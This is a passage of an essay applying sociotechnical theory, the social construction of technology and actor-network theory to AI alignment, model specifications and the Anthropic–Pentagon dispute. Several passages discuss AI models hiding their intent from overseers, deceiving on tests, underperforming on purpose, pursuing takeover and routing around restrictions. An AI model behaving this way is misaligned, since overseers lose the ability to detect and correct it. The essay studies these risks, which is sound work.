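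OpenAI agrees up to a point that better models need fewer rules. It used to tell models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but newer models learn to do so in training. For questions about values, however, it argues that intelligence alone does not determine the right trade-off, and that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and autonomous. That seems right to the extent that the disagreement is about values, because being skilled at a job does not give a worker special authority to decide what the job is for.

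The two companies also treat their documents as unfinished. OpenAI compares its document to a constitution supplemented by case law, and has added rules for autonomous agents and for users under 18 as its products changed. The document usually describes behavior OpenAI expects to achieve within about three months. Anthropic notes that some of its specialized models do not fully fit its constitution. It also says that several Claude models contributed to the text, which is a small step towards Cherns's idea that those who do a job should help design it. But the companies decide when to revise the documents, whereas composite miners could rearrange their own work the same day.

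### Whether the purpose carries over

OpenAI argues that a trained model may not share its developer's purpose, because it can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Training also cannot cover every context that arises once millions of people use a model.

This partly weakens the argument for discretion, because the cases designers can't foresee, and so leave open, are also likely to be the ones least like the model's training. A miner who meets an unfamiliar rock fall still wants to get the coal out and go home alive, but a developer has much less reason to assume that a model's aims will stay the same when its circumstances change.

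Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports encouraging experiments with older Claude models. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehavior to about zero when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Giving advice is quite different from acting, so the model had learned something more general than a set of correct answers. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

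The researchers also trained directly on cases like those in the test. This improved the test score but not the results of separate audits of the model's behavior, so a good score alone doesn't show whether training carries over beyond the test. The experiments support Anthropic's decision to explain its reasons instead of listing more cases. They are weaker evidence about how a model would act with real power over real events, since the near-zero result comes from one test built on fiction.

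OpenAI says existing training techniques help with unintended generalization but are not a complete solution. Before giving a new model much discretion, a developer therefore has to establish that it pursues the intended purpose in a range of situations very different from those in its training.

AI is easier to correct in one respect. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model and so change how every copy behaves, which no mine manager could do with miners. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and until then every copy may repeat it.

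The advice to correct deviations near their source works better for some errors than for others. If a model uses the wrong formula, the model or the user who asked for the calculation may well be the best one to catch it. But if the model has learned the wrong purpose, the model is the source of the deviation, and asking it to correct itself makes little sense. At a coal face, workmates with different temperaments and interests would notice a miner going astray, whereas reviewers that are copies of the same model may have the same fault.

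### Who decides what is essential

A defender of Cherns can reply that none of this refutes minimal critical specification. Cherns wanted designers to specify whatever is essential, and if nobody can be sure that a model shares the purpose, more becomes essential. This reply is fair, but it comes close to making the principle empty, because telling designers to specify what is essential doesn't help them unless they have some way to identify it.

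One way to decide what to specify is to compare the expected harm from a bad judgment with the expected harm from a bad rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model relying on judgment mistakenly helps with a weapon once in 100,000 requests, and that one such mistake is as bad as 10 million wrongful refusals. Judgment then does as much harm per request, on average, as 100 wrongful refusals. A flat ban does at most as much harm as one, even if every request is innocent. Judgment is better for the tone of an email, because mistakes do little harm and a fixed rule would annoy many people. This explains why both companies fix rules for rare catastrophes and leave style open.

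How much a designer should specify in advance depends on whose harms count. A ban on helping with weapons harms the biologist whose legitimate question is refused, and an attack harms strangers. When the stakes fall between those of building a weapon and writing an email, a developer, a hospital and a patient could each weigh the same harms and draw the line in different places.

At present the developers draw the line between what is specified in advance and what is left open. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI says that many changes have come from public feedback, but outsiders have no vote on them. The documents also reflect the companies' own interests. The 2025 Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. The University of Oxford's *Professor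 Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* credits Anthropic with being open about the uncomfortable fact that its own interests generally take precedence over those of users. Because the companies publish these documents, people can at least object to them.

Economists who study incomplete contracts would ask who holds the residual rights of control, the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A model may exercise a lot of discretion from day to day, but the developer keeps those rights as long as it can rewrite the document and retrain the model. Under Cherns's principle of compatibility, some of those rights would go to the people who have to live with the result.

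Plans to involve others in design are sometimes dropped under deadline pressure. Trist describes a British steel company that was preparing to build the most modern steelworks in Europe and planned workshops where managers, foremen, operators and shop stewards would design the organization together. Marshier ground than expected delayed construction and raised costs. The company never held the workshops. Instead, it hurriedly drew up an organization that brought back all the old roles, and Trist calls the consequences severe. A developer that revises its document every few months has even less time to involve other people.

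## How social groups settle what a technology is, and what "alignment" means

Anthropic and OpenAI decide what their models must never do, much as the Coal Board decided which experiments could continue. The social construction of technology studies all the groups that argue over a design, not only those with the power to decide. Pinch and Bijker based it on a rule from the sociology of science in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). The rule is that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way, so belief in X-rays, which exist, needs as much social explanation as belief in N-rays, which don't. Applied to machines, this means that a historian can't explain a design's success just by saying it worked, because people first had to agree on what working meant.

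The people who agree on what a device is belong to relevant social groups, and the members of each group share one understanding of it. A group may be an organization, such as an army, or people who have never met. Something counts as a problem with the device only if it is a problem for some group, so a historian has to find the groups before asking what the designers were trying to solve.

### From the high-wheeler to the air tire

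Pinch and Bijker object to conventional histories that arrange early bicycles in a line leading to the modern one, because people in the 1880s saw a range of designs as serious rivals. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 looks like an ancestor of today's bicycle, with its fairly low front wheel and a chain driving the rear one, but it failed commercially. Manufacturers sold several modified high-wheelers that later histories treat as amusing oddities.

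The high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, had its pedals fixed to a huge front wheel. One turn of the pedals gave one turn of the wheel, so for a wheel of radius r and a pedaling rate of n turns per minute, the speed was

v = 2πrn.

Athletic young men with money rode bicycles for sport and wanted speed, so manufacturers gave them bigger wheels. At 60 turns a minute, a 40-inch wheel travels at about 7 miles an hour, and a 56-inch wheel, like the one on the Rudge Ordinary of 1892, travels at about 10.

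Women and older men saw the high-wheeler as dangerous because the rider sat almost directly above the center of the wheel, and a brick in the road could throw the rider over the handlebars. Designers who wanted to solve this problem lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back, which led to machines such as the Bicyclette. Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretive flexibility" to describe how one group saw the high-wheeler as fast while another saw it as unsafe, and how each understanding led to different designs.

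The claim that social groups settle what a technology is goes further than saying that people feel differently about the same object. Pinch and Bijker quote the sociologist Michael Mulkay, who thought it was easy to show that the social meaning of television varies, but much harder to show that what counts as a working television set varies too. The bicycle example only partly meets this challenge, because a sportsman and an elderly clerk could disagree about whether the high-wheeler was a good bicycle but would have agreed about what happened when it hit a brick.

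Some of the problems had nontechnical solutions. A woman in a skirt could hardly ride a high-wheeler, and one solution was for people to accept women in trousers. In 1885 a magazine assured a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. People who never rode also mattered, including opponents of cycling who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels.

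Small wheels were safer, but they shook the rider. John Boyd Dunlop and others promoted the air-filled tire as a cure for vibration, while competing manufacturers put springs in the frame or saddle. Most engineers disliked the tire because they expected it to lose air and slip on muddy roads. The public thought it looked ridiculous. Sporting cyclists had no use for it, since their large wheels didn't vibrate much.

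Then someone fitted air tires to a racing bicycle, and the crowd laughed at it until it outpaced every rival. Race organizers were soon giving high-wheelers a considerable head start against low-wheeled bicycles with air tires, and before long no serious racer rode anything else.

Closure is the end of a controversy over a technology, when people take one design and its meaning for granted. Pinch and Bijker describe the racing episode as closure by redefining the problem. Sporting cyclists and the public accepted the tire as a way to go fast, although its promoters had offered it as a cure for vibration. In rhetorical closure, someone persuades people that the problem no longer exists. An advertisement for the Facile, a somewhat lower version of the high-wheeler, promised "almost absolute safety", though engineers knew the rider still sat too high and too far forward.

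By 1898, people could say "safety bicycle" without having to specify the low wheels, rear chain drive, diamond-shaped frame or air tires. Pinch and Bijker therefore date its invention to the period from 1879 to 1898 rather than to a single year. On their account, the design was settled when the relevant groups stopped seeing alternatives, well after every main component was available.

Pinch and Bijker leave out how the engineers came to accept the air tire. The engineers had the most technical objections, so their change of mind would have been the best test of the theory. The theory also doesn't fully explain the result of the race. Groups chose to measure speed, and to do it on a track, and Pinch and Bijker rightly point out that they could have chosen differently, since a track is unlike an ordinary road. But a slower tire would have lost the race whatever anyone thought of it. The bicycle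 case is better evidence about which problems designers try to solve than about whether their solutions work.

### Groups without a say

The political theorist Langdon Winner criticized the approach in a 1993 article. According to STS Infrastructures' *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, Winner accepted that people construct technologies socially, but thought that an account of how they do so should also cover the consequences for those who live with the result. He also asked about people who are affected by a technology but have no say in its design. A researcher who studies only the groups that argued over a design will tend to overlook anyone those groups excluded.

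The usual research method makes this worse. Bijker recommended finding groups by "rolling a snowball", which means interviewing a few people, asking them who else matters, and continuing until no new names come up. According to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a group is relevant when its members explicitly give the artifact a meaning. This approach easily finds the stone-throwers but may miss people who couldn't afford a bicycle.

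Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, object more broadly that Pinch and Bijker's diagrams place the groups around the artifact as if all had the same capacity to shape it. In the theory, closure comes when groups reach consensus, but this doesn't explain why one group's understanding prevails. Their example is the Edison Company, whose strength in the lighting industry Bijker attributes to its patents. A patent is useful only to a company that can afford to defend it, and Bijker doesn't examine what gave some companies that capacity. Klein and Kleinman want researchers to begin with the formal and informal rules that distribute money, authority and legal rights, and then ask what each group was able to do.

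They also compare Bijker's two accounts of the bicycle. In 1984, he and Pinch explained its development mainly through two groups of potential riders. His 1995 book gives manufacturers a larger part and adds Parliament, advertising and ideas about gender. The second history may be better, but the snowball method evidently doesn't guarantee a complete list of relevant groups.

Bijker's main theoretical addition was the technological frame, the set of goals, theories, rules of thumb and testing procedures that members of a group share. It works a little like a scientific paradigm. An engineer trained to judge bicycles by speed will notice some problems and miss others, even if nobody forbids considering them. This helps explain why groups can't reinterpret a device however they like. Klein and Kleinman call it an important first step, but find that Bijker introduces power late in his book and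 discusses it vaguely. Their criticism seems fair, since it is easier to use a frame to explain what a group wants than why that group prevails over others.

Bijker also asked readers to use his concepts as aids to noticing things, not as a procedure to follow mechanically. Klein and Kleinman reply that any set of concepts deserves that treatment, so the defense gives no reason to prefer his. In an earlier essay, *Do not despair*, Bijker (1990) had considered whether a constructivist can still take positions. He rejected both restoring science's old authority and staying silent, and expected to find the answer in particular cases. This partly answers Winner, although a researcher who judges case by case still needs some standard for judging.

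Other researchers filled some of the gaps. Kline and Pinch showed how gender roles affected the use of cars on American farms, where men converted them into mobile power sources. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, questioned whether designs stabilize at all, since manufacturers with flexible production kept redesigning the mountain bike. The criticism still leaves room for the modest claim that a finished design reflects which groups took part and how much power they had, and that different groups might have produced a different one.

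### Three meanings of alignment

People who work on AI give "alignment" meanings that differ as much as the two views of the high-wheeler. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, trace the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and others used it in research on AI systems that might one day take control from people. University and industry researchers adopted it over the next few years. In 2022, OpenAI researchers presented InstructGPT, a language model trained on human feedback. They wrote that large language models could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful, and were therefore not aligned with their users, so even a useless answer could now count as misalignment.

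Jha and colleagues note that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word has to say what should be aligned with what. They find three common answers.

| Meaning | What needs aligning | With what | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behavior that developers can measure on a task | The developers' intentions | A model invents a fact when asked for a summary |
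| Social judiciousness | AI systems in real use | A moral or social standard from outside the company | A recommender system gets the clicks its owner wanted and polarizes its audience |
| Takeover avoidance | What a very capable AI is trying to bring about | Aims that don't lead it to take over | An AI hides its aims until nobody can stop it |

The people who use these meanings behave somewhat like Pinch and Bijker's groups. Jha and colleagues cite a study by Roytburg and Miller, who found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly cite work from their own field. The two groups might misunderstand each other when they discuss a system like the recommender in the table. It does what its developers intended, so it is aligned in the sense of task reliability, but its social effects make it misaligned in another sense.

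Jha and colleagues also argue that work towards one kind of alignment can set back another. Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things as fact. People worried about misinformation want less of it, but those worried about AI takeover may object to reducing it, because a model with a more accurate picture of the world, including its own situation, could be better at deceiving its overseers or deliberately underperforming on tests.

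This example is weaker than it looks. Jha and colleagues do not measure the effect and list it as a question for future research. The objection also applies to nearly anything that makes a model more competent, so it is an argument against making AI more capable without better safeguards. It does little to help a developer decide whether to work on false statements in particular.

In Jha and colleagues' other example, developers train a model so that the reasoning it writes out before answering contains nothing objectionable. They cite work by Baker and colleagues suggesting that this can teach a model to hide its intent while the bad behavior continues. The same training makes the product look better to users and makes a dangerous aim harder for overseers to detect.

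Jha and colleagues conclude from such conflicts that no single ideal of alignment can unite the three. That doesn't follow, because one ideal can have parts that compete. For years, designers had to trade a bicycle's speed against its safety, but people could still sensibly ask for a good bicycle. The chain drive eased this conflict by turning a small wheel several times for each turn of the pedals, so riders no longer needed a big wheel to go fast. Jha and colleagues say that filtering a model's training data and having outsiders evaluate the model may serve several meanings of alignment at once. Whether methods like these can remove most of the conflict is a technical question that nobody can answer by analyzing the word "alignment".

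Some of the disagreement is about facts rather than values. Hardly anyone wants an AI takeover, and Jha and colleagues infer that researchers who give it low priority do so because they find it implausible. Competing priorities probably play a part too, since someone could think a takeover possible and still put present harms first. But to the extent that the groups disagree about facts, a compromise over terminology would not resolve the main disagreement.

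### Who fills in the meaning

The word "alignment" may have caught on partly because it is vague. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares it to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term with no fixed meaning that different groups can unite behind because each gives it its own meaning. Almost everyone can support AI that is "aligned with human values" as long as the humans and values are left unspecified.

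Developers who collect ratings of a model's answers must decide what to tell the raters to look for, if anything. Kirk and colleagues classify these instructions in two ways. Developers can ask for ratings of a specific trait, such as honesty, or just ask which answer is better. Developers can also define their terms in detail or let raters use their own judgment. Google researchers working on a model called LaMDA gave raters fairly detailed definitions and based their definition of safety on the company's own principles. Anthropic researchers named helpfulness and harmlessness as goals but mostly let the raters interpret them.

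The choice matters because developers who want a single standard often settle disagreements by majority vote. Suppose 30% of a developer's rater pool sincerely prefer a different kind of answer. If three raters judge each case, the minority view will win about 22% of the time. With 11 raters, that drops to about 8%. Adding raters makes the data more consistent, which looks like better quality, but it also nearly erases a view that almost a third of the pool holds. The developer should want that if the minority misread the instructions, but if they hold different values, the vote has settled a moral question without debate.

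"Alignment" has at least three fairly definite meanings, so "overloaded" is a somewhat more accurate description of it than "empty". But Kirk and colleagues are right that the word is empty in the general statements companies and researchers make. Their analysis also supplies some of what Klein and Kleinman found missing from the bicycle story. The people who write the guidelines have more influence than the raters, and the raters have more than the millions of users, who are not consulted.

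### Whether the argument is closing

The meaning of "alignment" changed after 2016 in a way that looks partly like closure by redefinition. The word had referred to the problem of controlling very powerful AI, but many developers came to use it for making a language model useful and polite. As with the air tire, a new group adopted something for reasons that its first promoters had not emphasized. Unlike the tire's promoters, who had no reason to complain about selling it to racers, researchers worried about AI takeover do have a complaint, because a company can now say that it works on alignment while doing nothing about the problem they wanted the word for.

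Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, favor the newer meaning of "alignment". Like the race track for the tire, a benchmark turns a vague question about quality into a result that everyone can see. Developers can readily measure whether a model follows instructions. They don't yet have a superintelligent system to test, so they have to rely on indirect evidence from weaker models about whether one would try to take over. Task reliability can therefore get more attention just because it is easier to score.

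Legislators have so far written "alignment" into law without fully settling what it means. Jha and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, mentions "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between kinds of alignment. A competent auditor could therefore test a model for demographic bias when the real worry is that it might copy itself to other computers, or test for self-copying when the real worry is bias. In practice, whoever writes the detailed standards will settle much of the meaning, and companies can afford to send more people to those discussions than most of their users can.

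The meaning of "alignment" has not yet reached closure. Researchers still publish papers about what the word means, and the groups that use it differently have not merged. New models also keep changing what is in dispute, so the case is more like Rosen's mountain bikes than the safety bicycle.

### The dispute over keeping humans in charge

Company leaders had a similar argument in November 2026 about what it means for humans to stay in control of AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that people should drive less if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February that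 society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Rivals objected without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier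 remarks.

Castro suggests that the leaders may be closer in practice than they sound, since Altman and Amodei both say that people must remain in control. But "human control" could mean that a person approves each important action, that people set the goals and check the results, or only that people can reverse a decision. A hospital could meet the last condition even if no doctor reviewed the AI's actions for months. Whether two companies agree therefore depends on which kind of control each would build into its products.

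In a related complaint, quoted by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". In Pinch and Bijker's terms, this is a charge of attempted rhetorical closure, which the makers of the Facile bicycle attempted when they advertised its safety. The accusation is easy to test in principle, by comparing what the companies' products let users and overseers do, but Amodei had an interest in making it. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and that day its shares dipped below their offering price.

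Amodei's own reply comes close to redefining the problem, by replacing the question of who should decide with the question of which tasks to automate, which gives him and his rivals less to disagree about. The distinction is useful at the extremes, since letting a car drive itself is different from letting AI govern. It becomes less clear when AI systems take on many tasks at once. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September and was speeding up the development of its next model. Writing a piece of code is a task, but a system that wrote most of its successors' code could gradually influence what they are like. Amodei seems to recognize this, because he also wants limits on AI that develops more powerful AI without meaningful human supervision.

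Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover, because voting and consumer choice lose force as AI replaces human work and thought. If they are right, a society could make a long series of sensible decisions about tasks and end up with the kind of handover that all these leaders say they oppose.

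Most of the people Mills quotes run or work for AI companies, but a larger public attaches other meanings to the technology. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data center in their community and 77% worried that data centers would raise electricity costs. Like the Victorians who threw stones at cyclists, these people have a view of the technology whether or not they use it. They may have some influence through elections and planning decisions, but more over where a company builds its data centers than over how it trains its models.

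### What agreement leaves open

If all these groups agreed that an AI system counts as "under human control" when it obeys every shutdown command in a standard test, courts and customers could use the phrase without confusion. But whether a system would obey when someone actually needed to shut it down would still depend on its training and the situation.

Agreement on what "alignment" means would have some effect on how models behave, because developers would train and test for that meaning. When speed became the accepted measure of a bicycle, manufacturers built faster bicycles. The social construction of technology can therefore help explain which properties developers try to give a model and whose concerns they neglect, but it can't establish whether they have succeeded. To that extent, the view of alignment as a property of the model still holds, since a model may have a dangerous disposition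 that no group has noticed or named.

Pinch and Bijker might answer that people also have to interpret the tests. They describe a dispute in solar physics over oscillations in the sun that a researcher named Hill reported and others failed to find. Hill saved his claim by changing the theoretical assumptions and arguing that the other methods weren't sensitive enough. Safety researchers can disagree in the same way. When a test finds no sign of deception, one may conclude that the model is honest, and another that it recognized the test. Better experiments can narrow such disagreements, though experts may argue for years about what the experiments show.

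Agreement among social groups doesn't determine whether the sun oscillates or whether a model has a hidden aim. If every group accepted a faulty test for hidden aims, the argument would end but the danger would remain. Cyclists who believed the advertisement for the Facile bicycle could find out on the road that it was less safe than claimed, and those who survived could buy a different one. With AI, people could reopen the question only if the failure left them able to change or withdraw the system.

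## Actor-network theory and how people and things come to act together

The social construction of technology can explain why cyclists came to compare tires by speed, but not why the air tire won the race. Actor-network theory is an attempt to fill this gap by counting the tire as a participant. Its best-known case is in *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986), which describes how three marine biologists tried to save the scallops of St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany.

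French demand for scallops had grown quickly, and the stock at nearby Brest had almost disappeared after hard winters, starfish attacks and year-round dredging. St Brieuc did better, partly because in spring and summer its scallops lose their coral, the bright roe that customers liked. Fishermen therefore stayed ashore for half the year, so the scallops' biology and diners' tastes together protected the stock without anyone planning it.

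### Scallops, fishermen and three biologists

On a trip to Japan, the biologists had seen scallop larvae attach to collectors, which are supports inside fine mesh bags hung in the sea. The larvae grew there, safe from predators, until they were big enough to live on the sea bed. The St Brieuc scallop was a different species, and nobody knew whether its larvae anchored. Fishermen had only seen the adults.

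Callon uses "translation" to mean redefining others' interests so that they act in line with a project. He divides it into four stages, which overlap in practice.

In the first, problematization, the biologists described everyone else in a way that made themselves indispensable. According to their reports, the fishermen cared about their long-term income, other scientists wanted to know more about a neglected species, and the scallops would multiply if they had shelter. All of this depended on finding out how the larvae anchor, which the biologists proposed to study. Callon's term for a point that everyone has to go through in this way is "obligatory passage point".

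The second stage, interessement, means putting something between a possible ally and whatever might draw it away. The mesh bags did this by physically separating the larvae from starfish, currents and dredges. The biologists showed the fishermen's representatives graphs of the falling stock and showed other scientists how little anyone had published on the subject.

Enrolment, the third stage, succeeds when the parties take up the roles assigned to them. Enrolling the larvae took the most work. They anchored best where the tidal currents were weakest and within five meters of the sea floor. They grew more slowly on straw, broom or horsehair, which let too little water through. Other scientists accepted the results provided the biologists acknowledged earlier research. The fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

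In the last stage, mobilization, a few individuals stand for many. About a hundred larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates represented the fishermen. Callon compares counting the larvae to counting votes. By November 1974, the biologists could speak for both populations in a lecture hall in Brest.

In the following years, the collectors stayed empty. The scallops from the first batch were growing in a protected part of the bay until fishermen broke in and dredged them up on Christmas Eve, in 1976 according to Taylor (2005). The biologists' director and funders began to have doubts. Callon's account ends with the biologists changing the collectors and starting a campaign to educate the fishermen.

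Although the alliance failed, people built others from what was left of it. Callon mentions that about ten years after the project began, there was an established body of knowledge about scallops, a community of specialists, and an organized group of fishermen with privileges to protect. By 1984 these fishermen earned about £25,000 a year after expenses for working five hours a week during half the year.

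### Settled for as long as it lasts

In that lecture hall, it seemed settled that the larvae anchored and that the fishermen wanted to restock the bay. According to actor-network theory, an outcome stays settled only while the network of people and things behind it holds together. Callon describes translation as "a process, never a completed accomplishment", and none of the three traditions comes closer than this to the process view of alignment.

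This answer is hard to dispute, partly because it leaves out how long a network will last, so it fits a network that lasts two years as well as one that lasts a century. One project that fell apart quickly can't show that most do, and some parts of a network are very durable. In *The Mangle of Practice*, a study of how physicists develop their instruments, Pickering (1993) points out that some cars and televisions do the same thing day after day. Someone who holds the property view could argue, without contradicting the scallop study, that a well-trained disposition is one of these durable parts.

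### The same terms for people and things

Pinch and Bijker had started from the rule that true and false beliefs should be explained in the same way, and Callon extended it to nature and society. His rule of generalized symmetry requires an observer to describe people and things in the same terms. In his account, the larvae that "refuse" to enter the collectors and the fishermen who disown their delegates are both dissidents.

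Callon objected that sociologists treated nature as uncertain and society as known, although they disagreed about classes and interests as much as biologists disagreed about larvae. He thought it was a mistake to start with a fixed list of social groups and what they wanted, as he believed Pinch and Bijker did. In his study, the biologists had guessed what the fishermen wanted, and on Christmas Eve the guess turned out to be wrong.

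The rule relies on a thin notion of agency, in which anything that affects what happens counts as acting. Callon warns readers not to take his language as anthropomorphism. He doesn't care whether the scallops' behavior comes from their genes or from a divine plan, and he attributes no motives to the currents.

But the biologists responded differently to the two refusals, altering the equipment for the larvae and trying to persuade the fishermen. Describing both refusals as dissidence leaves out the difference between them that determined how the biologists responded.

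### Who can speak for the scallops

In *Epistemological chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) made the best-known objection to the rule. As Pickering restates it, a sociologist who wants to include things has only two options. One is to study what scientists say about scallops, but those statements are the work of people, and sociologists of science were already studying them. The other is to report what the scallops really did, but biologists have the instruments and training to find that out, so the sociologist has to take their word for it.

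The scallop study is open to both criticisms. Callon worked from the project's papers and about twenty interviews, and he took his explanations for the empty collectors, such as water temperature, currents and predators, from the biologists. He leaves open whether the first anchorages were a fluke, although the whole project depended on the answer.

In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Callon and Latour (1992) answered the charge that the scallop study and Latour's essay on door-closers had brought back technological determinism by denying that there were only two options. Pickering reads their answer as an appeal to semiotics, the study of signs. In a text, a character can appear, fade, or change from a real thing into a social construct and back, and an analyst can follow it without deciding which it is. Pickering finds this ingenious but sees it as a retreat from things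 to texts. This seems right, since much of the theory's appeal was that it had found a place for real things such as starfish.

Pickering's better answer is that scientists don't know in advance what things will do either. His example is Donald Glaser, who built the first bubble chambers, a type of particle detector, in 1952. Glaser wanted to use them to study cosmic rays because he disliked the large teams that worked at particle accelerators. Cosmic rays arrive at random, so he needed a second detector to trigger the chamber at the right moment. Every arrangement he tried failed. He concluded that the tracks disappeared before the chamber could expand, so he moved to accelerators, where particles arrive at known times.

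A sociologist can record that the chamber showed no tracks and that Glaser then changed his goal, without judging the physics. So a modest version of the theory is still defensible, in which things have effects nobody planned and people revise their plans in response. This version also explains the air tire's success a little better than agreement among cyclists does.

### The Pentagon and the permitted uses of Claude

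The US military began using Claude in connection with its operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon asked in January 2026 to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But the government rejected any restrictions, according to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

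In Callon's terms, Anthropic and the Pentagon offered rival problematizations. Anthropic wanted its two limits to be the obligatory passage point for any military that wished to use Claude, while the Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept every lawful use before doing business with it.

The government's next step was a severe form of interessement, separating contractors from Anthropic much as the researchers in the scallop study separated larvae from starfish. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, on February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

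Enrolment then depended on whether judges would uphold the roles the government had assigned. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court | Federal appeals court |
| Law the government used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | For Anthropic, March 26 | For the government, April 8 |
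| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, September 25, by 2 to 1 |

The early rulings already showed the split. The appeals court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). In August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, the majority in Washington found "ample support" for the other designation (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The rulings apply different laws, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but Anthropic was cleared under one law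 and still labeled a risk under the other.

Mobilization raises the question of who can speak for Claude. A developer normally vouches for its own model, but Anthropic could hardly do that for a customer that didn't trust the company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes two of the appeals judges, Gregory Katsas, who said the model was "still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao, who called it a "black box". According to the article, both also suggested that the government's lack of trust in Anthropic helped to justify seeing its tools as a potential risk.

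In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Thayer argues that the military faces uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason why a contractor shouldn't use Claude for non-military work.

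The network could still change, because on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the case was still open in November.

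### What the description adds

An ordinary political account of the dispute would be shorter. The government wanted unrestricted use, its supplier refused, the government used its legal powers against the supplier, and judges disagreed about how far to defer to the government. This account covers most of what happened, since according to the order reproduced by the Volokh Conspiracy, Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation.

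Actor-network theory adds Claude to the list of actors in the dispute. The model's unpredictability gave two judges a reason to side with the government, and they might have been harder to persuade if anyone could have shown exactly how it would behave in the field. But the dispute over terms would have remained, and reporters noticed the judges' remarks without using the theory. The scallops mattered much more in their case than Claude did in this one, because empty collectors would have ruined the project even if every fisherman had kept his word.

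The theory also makes the two sides look more equal than they were. Callon wanted to explain how three researchers with little authority came to speak for thousands of fishermen and scallops, so he treated power as a result of building alliances. But in this dispute, the government already had the power to exclude suppliers. Latour (1999) acknowledges that critics had often called the theory managerial and Machiavellian. Their criticism is understandable because the theory describes network builders in much more detail than the rules and resources they started with.

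It is more useful for checking whether a list of participants is complete. Someone reviewing the Utah acne pilot could ask what has to keep working for patients to get the right cream. The answer would include phone cameras and bathroom lighting, as well as physicians and the model.

### Things that pursue goals

Pickering kept much of Callon's symmetry between people and things but made an exception for intentions. People imagine a future and try to bring it about, and he saw no reason to think that televisions or DNA do the same. In 1993, this was a safe way to distinguish people from things. An AI agent on a long software task now works much as Glaser did. It starts with a goal, runs into an obstacle, tries something else, and sometimes revises the goal.

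The thin notion of agency lets an observer describe what such a system does without first deciding whether it has intentions. But it puts the system in the same category as an ocean current, which responds very differently to being blocked. If currents carry equal numbers of larvae out of a bay through each of five channels, closing four will save about 80% of those larvae. If an AI agent has five ways around a restriction and looks for one that works, closing four may achieve nothing.

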